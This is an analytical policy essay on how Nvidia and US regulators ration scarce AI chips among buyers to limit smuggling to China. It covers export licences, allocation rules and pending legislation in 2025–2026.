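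That is probably just enough for the company as a whole. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If high-risk buyers diverted 30% of what they received and nobody else diverted any, they would have bought about 10% of the chips. All of this is approximate. Some of Nvidia's growth will come from higher prices, customers' forecasts aren't firm orders, and Huang said that growth without supply limits would be "a lot higher".

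Sellers have a reason to overstate demand, so rental prices are a useful check. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that the median price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025. Rental prices for older chips usually fall. The rise has continued, according to *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), an account of Nvidia's November earnings call published by the Chinese financial website Eastmoney. Nvidia said on the call that some customers had renewed contracts for H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price, and that B300 rental prices had risen more than 60% since launch.

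Cloud companies' order backlog had meanwhile reached $2.5 trillion, up from $2 trillion three months earlier. It consists of customers' orders for cloud services, some for years ahead. The backlog is why these companies want more chips, but it doesn't measure how many buyers are waiting for a B300 this month.

Memory seems to be the worst supply shortage. IFP found that all three large makers of the fast memory in AI chips had sold their 2026 output. One of them, Micron, had warned that it could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. Nvidia has since committed to buy much more memory. Tom's Hardware reports that multiyear memory agreements account for most of the latest increase in Nvidia's supply commitments, which total $390 billion.

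Capacity for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, has also been short. IFP reports that Nvidia had reserved more than half of TSMC's projected 2026 output of the type of packaging it needs, and that TSMC had taken more orders than it could fill through at least the middle of that year. In November, Nvidia announced agreements with several other packaging companies, which may have eased the shortage, though Nvidia told investors that demand still exceeded supply.

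### Buyers without power

A low-risk buyer can't use chips until it has a building and electricity for them. Huang said in August that customers often have to secure the space and power two or three years ahead. If 25% of the low-risk buyers in the worked example had no site ready, only 90 of their 120 orders could be delivered this quarter. The supplier would have chips left over despite its long waiting list. It could store them until the sites were ready, but it would earn nothing on them in the meantime, and they would lose value as newer models came out.

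According to Eastmoney, Nvidia told investors in November that it allocates supply first to customers with ready sites and funding in place, and that customers cannot pay more to move up the queue.

Giving priority to buyers whose data centres are ready should incidentally hinder some smugglers. OBON, the Thai company that Bloomberg's sources identified as the buyer in the Super Micro case, had no known data centre big enough for its servers, so it should have been near the back of the queue even if nobody suspected it. But a buyer with a finished data centre in Malaysia and a Chinese tenant would be near the front, because readiness is good evidence that the chips will run where the buyer says but very little evidence of who will use them.

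### The H200 and the H20

Nvidia moved manufacturing capacity away from Chinese orders in March 2026. According to IFP, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia restarted production and had made about 250,000 more by early March. Beijing hadn't yet approved the imports, so Nvidia reportedly stopped making H200s and used that TSMC capacity for Vera Rubin, its next generation of chips, which American customers wanted. Later that month, Huang said H200 production would resume because the approvals had come through.

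This is the clearest real case in favour of reallocation. Nvidia stopped because of Beijing's delay, but the factories would have been just as useful to other customers if Nvidia had stopped because it distrusted the buyers.

Making B200s for lower-risk buyers instead of H200s for China can increase the total computing power produced. Both chips use the same kind of memory stack. An H200 has six and a B200 has eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would supply 75,000 B200s. IFP calculates that each H200 made for China therefore displaces B200 production with 1.7 times its processing performance. The chips' TPP figures give the same ratio, since 75,000 × 36,000 is about 1.7 times 100,000 × 15,832. The calculation assumes that memory is the only limit on production and that its supply can't grow.

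The H200s that Nvidia had already made were much harder to sell. Its sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 127,000 a year later and 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. If none of the stock had sold, Nvidia would have had about 950,000 H200s by March. IFP found only weak evidence that sending existing H200s to China would deprive American buyers of chips at current prices.

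Few companies wanted to buy H200s even though the ones in data centres were fully rented, probably in large part because electricity was short. A B200 draws 1,000 watts and an H200 draws 700, but the B200 has more than twice the TPP. A company with a fixed electricity supply therefore gets about 1.6 times as much computing power from B200s as from H200s.

A lower price might still have attracted American buyers. Chinese customers were reportedly offered H200s at about $27,000, while online prices in the United States were roughly $30,000 to $34,000. But large cloud companies negotiate their own discounts and may already have been able to buy for less than $27,000.

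The H20, the weaker chip made for China, had even fewer possible buyers. Its TPP is about 2,400, 15% of an H100's. When Washington began requiring licences for it in April 2025, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use. The following quarter it reported selling about $650 million of H20s to a single customer outside China, so there was some demand elsewhere, but not nearly enough to absorb the supply.

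Waiting for the original market to reopen didn't help much. *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China* reports that the Trump administration told Nvidia in the summer of 2025 that it would allow H20 sales again. But in November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that sizable Chinese orders had "never materialized", which she blamed on geopolitics and growing competition in China (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025).

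A supplier can reallocate most easily before it makes the chip. It can put memory and packaging capacity into whichever model lower-risk buyers want, but it can sell a finished H200 only to a buyer who wants that model. A company that designs a chip specifically for a risky market gives up most of this flexibility at the design stage.

### Sales through server makers

A server maker can run out of low-risk buyers even when Nvidia can't meet overall demand for its chips. One that depends on neoclouds and resellers may have 100 chips but low-risk orders for only 70. It then has to sell the other 30 to riskier buyers or leave them unsold.

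A server maker may worry that Nvidia will give it fewer chips next time if it sells its current batch slowly. Nvidia could reduce that fear by promising not to cut a server maker's future allocation for refusing a suspicious buyer. It could also take the chips back and give them to a server maker with safer orders.

Salespeople have their own reasons to resist putting lower-risk buyers first. A company may earn the same from either buyer, but a salesperson whose commission depends on the risky account loses money when the chips go to a colleague's customer. The Super Micro co-founder accused of getting holds lifted was also in charge of winning business. Companies could still pay the original salesperson commission on reallocated chips, so that salespeople don't lose money by reporting a doubtful customer. They could also let staff who earn no commission decide who gets scarce chips.

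### Existing contracts

Nvidia has already promised much of its future supply. Amazon's cloud business alone is adding two million GPUs between the summer of 2026 and July 2028. Most commitments of this size are presumably to low-risk buyers, so they leave fewer chips that could reach a smuggler. They also leave fewer that Nvidia can redirect if it becomes suspicious of a buyer.

A supplier that has accepted an order can't simply give the chips to another buyer it prefers. Nvidia has been reluctant to change even the prices of accepted orders. Tom's Hardware reports that the company absorbed higher costs in late 2026 to honour agreed prices.

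Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model sales law that every US state except Louisiana has adopted, excuses a seller that delivers late or short when an unforeseen event or good-faith compliance with a government order has made full delivery impracticable. The seller must then divide what it can deliver among its customers in a way that is "fair and reasonable", and it may include regular customers who have no current contract.

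A boom in demand usually doesn't excuse a supplier's failure to deliver. A supplier that accepts orders for 150 chips when it can make only 100 has taken a foreseeable risk, and higher memory prices alone wouldn't excuse it either. The supplier has a much better case if BIS starts requiring a licence after the contract is signed. Even then, the section doesn't mention diversion risk, so the supplier might have to persuade a court that serving safer customers first was fair.

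The seller can avoid most of this argument by writing the policy into its contracts. It could make delivery conditional on finding out who owns the buyer and where the chips will go, and reserve the right to delay an order if the answers change. Contracts with foreign buyers may fall under other countries' laws, so clear terms are even more useful there.

### Antitrust law

US antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may decide whom to deal with, provided it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. The Robinson-Patman Act restricts charging competing American buyers different prices for the same goods, but it expressly preserves a seller's right to select its customers.

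Agreements between competitors are riskier. If Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to refuse the same neocloud, the neocloud could accuse them of an illegal boycott. Server makers that shared information about suspicious buyers could face the same accusation if they then agreed on which ones to refuse. Each company is safer if it makes its own decision and records the reasons.

Given its size, Nvidia couldn't rely on *Colgate* to protect it if it penalized a customer for buying AMD's chips by moving it to the back of the queue. A customer that Nvidia refused for good reasons might still suspect that it was being punished for buying from AMD. Some other jurisdictions, including the European Union, can be stricter with dominant companies that cut off existing customers. None of this prevents a supplier from serving lower-risk buyers first, but it is a good reason to write down the criteria for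 grading buyers and apply them consistently.

### Nvidia's wish for many customers

A supplier that looks only at this quarter's revenue can overlook what it loses by abandoning a buyer. The hyperscalers pose the lowest smuggling risk of Nvidia's large customers, but they also design chips that compete with Nvidia's. When an analyst asked Kress in November whether Nvidia would accept lower profits to defend its market share against those chips, she didn't answer directly.

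The smaller buyers mostly don't design their own chips. Huang told investors in August that customers outside the hyperscalers made up about half of the business and that this half was growing by 100% a year. Their share of data-centre revenue that quarter was slightly lower, at 45%. Sales for national AI projects, mainly through regional neoclouds, had more than tripled in a year.

Nvidia has also tied its own income to some of these companies. Tom's Hardware reports $32 billion of agreements under which Nvidia guarantees neoclouds a minimum revenue and takes a share of their rental income above that minimum. If one of these neoclouds lost its chip supply, Nvidia could lose its share of the rental income and might have to pay on the guarantee.

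These are good reasons for Nvidia to want many customers, but they do little to justify supplying suspicious ones. A small company in Osaka with a known owner and a finished data centre can be a low-risk buyer. But checking 200 companies that want 500 chips each costs Nvidia far more than checking one cloud company that wants 100,000. If Nvidia saves money by treating every small buyer as risky, it will become more dependent on the hyperscalers without necessarily stopping many smugglers.

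### The 2026 white list

In 2026, Nvidia reportedly tried something close to this policy in Asia by drawing up a white list of customers cleared to buy its AI chips. More than half of its previous customers reportedly failed the first review. Neoclouds fared particularly badly, according to Nair's Reuters article, *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*. The original Financial Times report relied on three unnamed people, and Reuters couldn't immediately confirm it.

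Nvidia concentrated its checks on Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Its staff visited customers' data centres, verified contracts and interviewed end users, while the Commerce Department provided oversight and political support. The checks were meant to separate genuine businesses from shell companies set up to forward chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. Companies that failed can make changes and apply again.

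Removing more than half of the customers may have affected far fewer than half of the chips. Suppose ten companies buy 90% of the chips in a region and 40 others share the rest equally. Nvidia could remove 30 of the small ones and lose only 7.5% of its sales there. The reports give neither the number of companies still on the list nor how much the removed companies used to buy, so it's impossible to tell how many chips became available to other buyers.

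Nvidia's later results suggest that the list didn't leave it with many unsold chips. Its revenue from data-centre customers other than hyperscalers rose 18% in the quarter to October 2026, by which time the list was presumably in use. In the November call that Eastmoney describes, Kress attributed the growth mainly to deliveries of Vera Rubin to leading neoclouds and to AI laboratories that had started building their own data centres. This growth would be expected if Nvidia were moving chips from obscure buyers to well-known ones, but also if the excluded companies had never bought much.

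Nvidia hasn't published its criteria. The Next Web points out that an honest operator could fail because of a shareholder it can't easily explain, and wouldn't know what to change before applying again. Secrecy makes it harder for smugglers to prepare the right documents, but Nvidia could publish the basic requirements, such as proof of ownership and of a power supply, without revealing how it checks them.

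A white list is also less flexible than a ranking. Under a ranking, Nvidia can make a doubtful buyer wait while safer customers want the chips, then supply it in small batches once their demand is met. A company left off a white list gets nothing, even when chips are plentiful. Excluding such companies costs Nvidia little revenue during a shortage, but if demand fell, Nvidia would need the sales more and would be under pressure to lengthen the list.

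### The November 2026 shipment halt

In late November Nvidia went much further and stopped server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, which carries a Financial Times report, Dell and Super Micro told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. The halt came about a week after BIS introduced the new licence requirements. People with knowledge of the matter said Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply.

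Nvidia could stop these orders without being the seller because Dell and Super Micro depend on it for chips. That makes it harder to accept that Nvidia can do little about its customers' customers. It could presumably use the same influence to stop a single suspicious order if it knew about the order in time.

Nobody has publicly reported where the halted servers went, and it was unclear in late November whether the halt was temporary, according to The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia*. The server makers may be storing finished machines while buyers apply for licences, or may have sold some elsewhere. Nvidia may also have sent chips that weren't yet in servers to other customers. Finished servers are harder to redirect than loose chips because another buyer might need different cooling or networking.

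The size of the halted orders is also unknown. Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion of revenue in 2025, but that includes some sales to Taiwan and China, and most chips sold through the subsidiary never enter Singapore.

Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, had planned to rent computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. After the new rules, some banks stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project, enough to buy about 9,000 B200s at the price Datasection paid in Japan. If Aolani can't take delivery, a cloud company with a finished building in Texas could probably use the chips within weeks.

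Financial results may eventually show whether the chips went to other buyers. On 17 November, before news of the halt, Nvidia forecast about $130 billion of revenue for the quarter to January 2027. If it meets that forecast and its inventory doesn't rise unusually fast, it probably found other buyers for most of the chips it still held. Dell or Super Micro would hold the servers already built for Malaysia, so a rise in their inventories would be a better sign that the halt left machines idle.

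### Selling only to authorised operators

Some officials have favoured a stricter approach in which only authorised companies may run the chips and everyone else rents computing power from them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described a version of this to Congress in June 2025. He said allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran both the data centre and the cloud service, according to the Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*.

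This would let the seller check a few dozen large operators instead of hundreds of companies, and the operators' sites would be big enough for landlords and electricity companies to confirm. Customers that are too risky to own chips could still use them. In the worked example, the high-risk buyers could rent from a trusted operator instead of receiving 20 chips that they might send to China. If one of these buyers turned out to be a front, the operator could cut off its access the same day, whereas nobody could recall chips already sent to China.

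But renting replaces diversion with remote access. A Chinese company that can rent 10,000 chips in Johor has little need to smuggle them. The operator renting out the chips therefore has to find out who its customers are, which the November 2026 rule already pushes it to do.

Many countries also want their own cloud companies. Kress told investors in August that a country can give land and power to a regional operator "in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler". This matters when electricity is scarce, because even an approved American operator can't use the chips without a site. Some governments and companies want data centres with no connection to outside networks, which they can't get by renting from a public cloud.

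American officials have been divided for similar reasons. They worry about chips reaching China through other countries, but they also want those countries to build AI systems on American technology before China offers a good alternative. A rule that every Malaysian bank must rent from an American company could push some banks towards Chinese suppliers. It would also give the hyperscalers more power over who gets computing time, and Nvidia would have to sell more chips to companies that compete with it.

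A milder version would authorise any operator that passes the same tests, whatever its nationality. It would admit a well-run Japanese or Malaysian company and exclude an American one like Hao Global. This would require more checking than a list of well-known American cloud companies, but it is the better proposal because an American headquarters is weak evidence of low diversion risk.

Any such scheme still depends on what an operator has to prove. Megaspeed ran real data centres and leased access to Chinese companies, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. It would have looked like a natural candidate for approval, so the tests would have to cover every chip an operator has bought, not just the ones it can show a visitor.

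## How governments ration chips among buyers

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a scheme for approved operators and a quota for most countries. The US government has since begun licensing sales of older chips to China under conditions, and Congress has considered giving American buyers a legal right to buy first. None of these policies simply gives priority to the buyers least likely to divert chips.

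### Country quotas

The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan and Germany, had no quota. China and other countries under US arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Dividing that by the TPP of one H100 gives the number of chips:

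790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

The quota of about 50,000 H100s was meant to last a country from 2025 to the end of 2027, though the country could double it by signing a security agreement with the United States. BIS would normally have approved licences until a country used up its quota and refused them afterwards. Each buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these orders didn't count towards the quota.

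Large data-centre operators were exempt from the quotas if they met security standards and won BIS's approval. An approved operator from the United States or an allied country had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in those countries and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. A cloud company with the equivalent of two million H100s could therefore have put up to 500,000 outside the United States and allied countries, including up to 140,000 in Malaysia, nearly three times Malaysia's default quota. Operators based in other countries could also apply, under separate national limits.

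The 7% limit gave Malaysia a way to get far more computing power, provided that a foreign company ran it. That was partly the purpose. The White House fact sheet announcing the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls it essential that the world's AI "runs on American rails".

Quotas would have made the largest alleged diversion scheme, the Super Micro case, much harder. Epoch AI estimates that it involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents, all sold to one company in Southeast Asia. That is nearly three times a default quota, so BIS would have had to notice. The small-order exemption was easier to exploit, since thirty shell companies buying 1,700 H100s each could have brought in 51,000 without using any of the quota.

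A quota also does not determine which buyers within a country get chips. If a company planning to send its servers to Shenzhen got its licence first, a hospital group that applied later might have found the quota used up. The default quota did not depend on a country's size, so India had the same allocation as Luxembourg.

Nobody knows how well this would have worked. Shortly before companies had to start complying on 15 May 2025, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains. BIS objected, among other things, that the rule downgraded dozens of friendly countries to second-tier status. The Trump administration instead negotiated with individual governments, starting with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that month. When BIS formally rescinded the rule in November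 2026, it said the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) is named for the resemblance between the old rule and its November replacement. The resemblance is limited, because the new rule requires licences for more countries but does not cap how many chips any of them may receive.

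### Selling older chips to China

The January 2026 rule rations chips to only one country, China, which is the main target of the controls. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can read and write its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is well below the TPP limit, AMD's MI325X is just below it, and Nvidia's B200 is far above it.

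The chip must already be on sale in the United States. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory has to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter described. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely. The exporter has to name any remote users in China and certain other countries.

The easier review covers only exports sent directly from the United States to China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse a shipment from a third country to China, or a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. Tencent could therefore get a licence for H200s in Shenzhen more easily than for the same chips in Singapore. To qualify for the easier review, chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China, and the US government collects a 25% tariff when they enter. At the $27,000 that Chinese buyers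 reportedly paid for an H200, the tariff would be up to $6,750 a chip.

Two more conditions are meant to protect American buyers. One caps total shipments of a chip to China at half the amount the exporter has shipped to customers for use in the United States. IFP estimates what this allows from past sales. If Nvidia had sold about 2.1 million H200s by the end of 2025, and three-quarters of them went to the United States, the cap is:

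2,100,000 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 787,500

AMD had sold far fewer MI325Xs, so its cap is about 29,600. Allowing for errors in the sales figures, IFP estimates that the cap for both companies is at most about one million chips.

The cap offers less protection than it appears to because it is based on every unit shipped to American customers since the chip went on sale, including those from 2024, when the H200 was new. By late 2025 hardly anyone was buying H200s, so Nvidia could have sent nearly all its 2026 production to China and stayed within the limit.

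The other condition could be much stricter. The exporter must certify that filling the Chinese order won't delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States, or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

### Testing for crowding out

BIS published no method for checking those claims, so IFP proposed one in March 2026. The method tests for crowding out, though IFP calls the problem "diversion". It treats chips in stock differently from chips Nvidia has yet to make.

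IFP found only weak evidence that any American customer would have bought the H200s in stock at the $27,000 price offered to China, because H200 sales had already collapsed. Some customers could reportedly get the chip for as little as $17,000 to $19,000.

IFP's standard for chips in stock is stricter than it needs to be. An export fails if there is a single willing American buyer, even if that buyer wants eight chips and the Chinese order is for 75,000. A more sensible rule would be to count how many chips American customers would buy at the Chinese price and hold back that number.

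For new production, IFP checks whether the chips use the same inputs as chips for American customers, whether at least one of those inputs is scarce, and whether American customers would otherwise benefit from the scarce input. It found strong evidence for all three. An H200 needs the same scarce memory and packaging capacity as nearly all the leading American AI chips. IFP also estimates that about 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and Nvidia's switch from H200s to Vera Rubin chips in March 2026 suggests that American customers would have benefited.

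On this reasoning, the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia had made for China by then probably crowded out American buyers, but the 700,000 it already had in stock probably didn't.

An exporter would find the supply certification hard to sign honestly if BIS read it literally. It covers delays to any of the exporter's advanced chips, including processors for gaming cards. IFP cites reports that Nvidia planned to cut production of some gaming cards by 30% to 40% because AI chips needed the memory. Huang also said in March that Nvidia would fall short of customer demand. Nvidia could reasonably argue that old H200s in a warehouse don't contribute to either shortage, but it couldn't reasonably say the same of H200s it has yet to make.

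To check this, BIS would need information from companies other than the applicant. Nvidia knows its own order book but doesn't know what TSMC would do with spare capacity, so IFP suggests that BIS ask TSMC and the memory makers directly.

The certification also does not cover some sales to China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, worth more than $35 billion at list price. Nvidia designed the card to stay within the export limits, so presumably nobody has to certify anything about American supply before it ships. Making three million cards must still take a lot of factory capacity.

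### How many B200s an H200 displaces

IFP's estimate that 100,000 new H200s displace about 75,000 B200s comes from the six memory stacks in an H200 and the eight in a B200, and it holds if the supply of stacks can't grow. The B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and the H200 about 1,979 trillion, so the computing power lost for each unit exported is:

(6 ÷ 8 × 4,500) ÷ 1,979 ≈ 1.7

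IFP concludes that for every newly made H200 China gets, the United States loses more computing power than China gains. The ratio of U.S. loss to Chinese gain is higher for some other chips, reaching about 2.6 for Microsoft's Maia 200.

This assumes that every memory stack in an H200 would otherwise have gone into a B200, and that all of those B200s would have gone to American customers. The table relaxes both assumptions. Its last column assumes American customers would have received 75% of the extra B200s, in line with their share of the world's AI computing power.

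| Share of the memory that B200s would have used | B200s lost per 100,000 H200s | Computing power lost per unit exported | Part lost by American buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 75,000 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 75% | 56,250 | 1.3 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 37,500 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 25% | 18,750 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

So IFP's conclusion holds if memory is completely fixed, even if a quarter of the lost B200s would have gone abroad. It fails once the share in the first column drops below about 78%. American buyers would then still lose chips, but they would lose less computing power than China gained.

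The supply of memory can reasonably be treated as nearly fixed in 2026, since IFP doesn't expect new plants at SK Hynix or Micron to reach mass production before 2027. Samsung planned to raise its capacity by almost half, but it has only about a fifth of the market, and most of the increase was for a newer type of memory that neither the H200 nor the B200 uses.

The assumption is weaker for orders that Nvidia would fill later. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia expects to pay for $203 billion of its supply commitments in its next financial year, and Nvidia's multiyear memory contracts give memory makers a reason to build plants. In the short run, though, these contracts may mostly move memory from one customer to another. If Nvidia gets extra memory for H200s by outbidding Google, the H200 order crowds out Google's customers instead of Nvidia's.

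The ratio of 1.7 also holds only if memory is the input that limits production. A B200 contains two large processor dies and an H200 only one. If wafers were the bottleneck, 100,000 H200s would therefore displace about 50,000 B200s, and the ratio would fall to 1.1. Vera Rubin chips can't use the H200's memory stacks, but they still compete with it indirectly because SK Hynix and Micron make the layers for both types of memory with the same manufacturing process.

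The 1.7 figure is therefore a fair estimate for H200s made in early 2026, but it would be a poor one for any that Nvidia might make in 2028. For the 250,000 H200s made by March, the figure implies a loss of up to 187,500 B200s. That loss occurred when the memory went into the H200s, whether or not the chips ever reached China.

### Licensed chips and delivered chips

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published normally confidential licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

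EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers. Nvidia received approval to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. AMD received approval to sell 75,000 each to DiDi, Kuaishou, a ByteDance subsidiary and a Tencent subsidiary. The repeated 75,000 figure looks like a ceiling for each licence. If so, ByteDance and Tencent, counting their subsidiaries, could each buy twice that amount by using both suppliers.

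The AMD approvals appear to exceed the volume cap. They total 300,000 chips, about ten times what IFP estimated AMD could export under the January rule. Some of the approvals may be for the MI308, a weaker chip that AMD made for China, or BIS may apply the cap when chips ship rather than when it grants the licence. Otherwise, either IFP's sales figures were badly wrong or BIS didn't enforce the cap.

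An approval doesn't mean that anyone received a chip. BIS's tables, dated 11 May, mark these transactions "Approved, not shipped". Later reports give only scattered figures for what happened next:

| Stage | Number of chips |
| --- | --- |
| Companies asked to sell, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved | 879,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Implied by Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October 2026 | about 89,000 |
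| Reached several large Chinese internet companies | about 10,000 each |

The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people quoted in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Beijing had let in some H200s but refused to approve large imports because it doesn't want Chinese companies to depend more on American technology. An earlier report suggested Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total for training AI models, and wanted companies to run their models on Chinese chips.

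The fourth row is $2.4 billion, Nvidia's sales of licensed H200-generation products to China that quarter, divided by $27,000 a chip. At that price the chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them as sales that quarter. The Hong Kong stock is also slightly larger than the number of Nvidia chips BIS had approved by May, which was at most 579,000 after subtracting AMD's 300,000. BIS may have approved more since then, or the sources may have given a rough number.

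On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping Hopper AI chips to China, but she didn't explain why (Mathur, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, 2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused the deliveries before then (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026).

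If the Hong Kong figure is right, the result was poor for almost everyone, because neither American nor Chinese companies were using a stock about as large as Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The stock is also a tempting target for smugglers. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of chips had already entered China through intermediaries and indirect routes.

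### The case for selling and the case against

When BIS published the January rule, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". President Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

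Nvidia argues that Chinese developers who write software for its chips will probably keep buying them, while those who can't get them will learn to use Chinese chips instead. In July 2025, Huang made this case for selling the weaker H20, saying that "we want the American tech stack to be the global standard" (Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*).

Critics think the chips matter more than the software habits. Mast said at a hearing in January that if Nvidia sold its chips freely to China, the Chinese Communist Party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*, 2026). IFP estimated that a million H200s would give Chinese AI laboratories about four times as much computing power as China's factories could supply in 2026.

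Critics also point to the licensing records. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have ties to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that the Commerce Department did a serious security review before approving the sales (Korea JoongAng Daily, *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*). The committee also says Nvidia asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help deliver the chips. Nvidia replied that its licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" (The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026).

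Beijing's refusals have weakened both sides' predictions. Nvidia's argument depends on China accepting the chips, but the Chinese government chose to protect its own chipmakers even when Washington was willing to sell. The large shipments of H200s that critics predicted didn't arrive either, though only because of a decision Beijing could reverse at any time. The critics have the stronger argument on new production, because American buyers wanted the same factory capacity. The economic cost to American buyers was small for H200s that had already been in a warehouse for months, so the case against selling those chips rests almost entirely on what China would do with them.

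### A first claim for American buyers

Congress has tried to write priority for American customers into law. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, passed the Senate in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. According to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*, a company seeking a licence to export advanced chips would have had to certify that it had offered them to American buyers first, had no backlog of American orders, and didn't expect the export to create one. It also couldn't have offered foreign customers better prices or terms, and the foreign buyer couldn't have used the chips to compete with American companies outside its home market.

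Supporters of the bill said American start-ups shouldn't have to wait behind Chinese technology giants. Opponents doubted there was much of a domestic shortage and warned that the bill would push friendly countries towards other suppliers. The doubts about a shortage look weaker after a year in which Nvidia couldn't meet demand.

But the shortage would also have made the bill much harsher than a rule giving American buyers priority. There were about 114 orders for every 100 chips, based on rough figures from Nvidia's August forecast, so a company could hardly have certified that it had no American backlog. The bill would have worked as a ban until supply caught up, and then stopped mattering just as suppliers became keener to find buyers.

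Congress removed the GAIN AI Act from the final defence bill in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. On 3 December 2026, Huang told senators that the best chips should go to American companies first. Banks reminded him that he had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States. Huang said he didn't recall saying so and didn't know the details of the bill (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

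Banks now backs the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Mast introduced in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–2 on 21 January 2026, with one member voting present (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). As introduced, the bill would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China. Congress could then block a licence by enacting a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted.

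The committee added a two-year ban on sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 (Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026)). The version now before Congress would ban sales of chips of that class to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would limit Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad.

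Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to put the AI OVERWATCH Act into this year's final defence bill. At that time, they hadn't released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, although the White House could still press for changes.

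Eastland describes the AI OVERWATCH Act as mainly a ban on certain sales. It would help American buyers by removing Chinese competition for Blackwell chips, but the administration had already refused to license those chips for China. The act wouldn't give a start-up in Ohio priority over a bank in Singapore for chips, though the GAIN AI Act came closer to doing so.

### Domestic buyers and low-risk buyers

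Putting American buyers first depends on where the buyer is, while putting low-risk buyers first depends on where the chips are likely to end up. The two aims often lead to the same decision, as when a supplier turns away an unknown company in Bangkok and sells the chips to a large cloud company in Texas.

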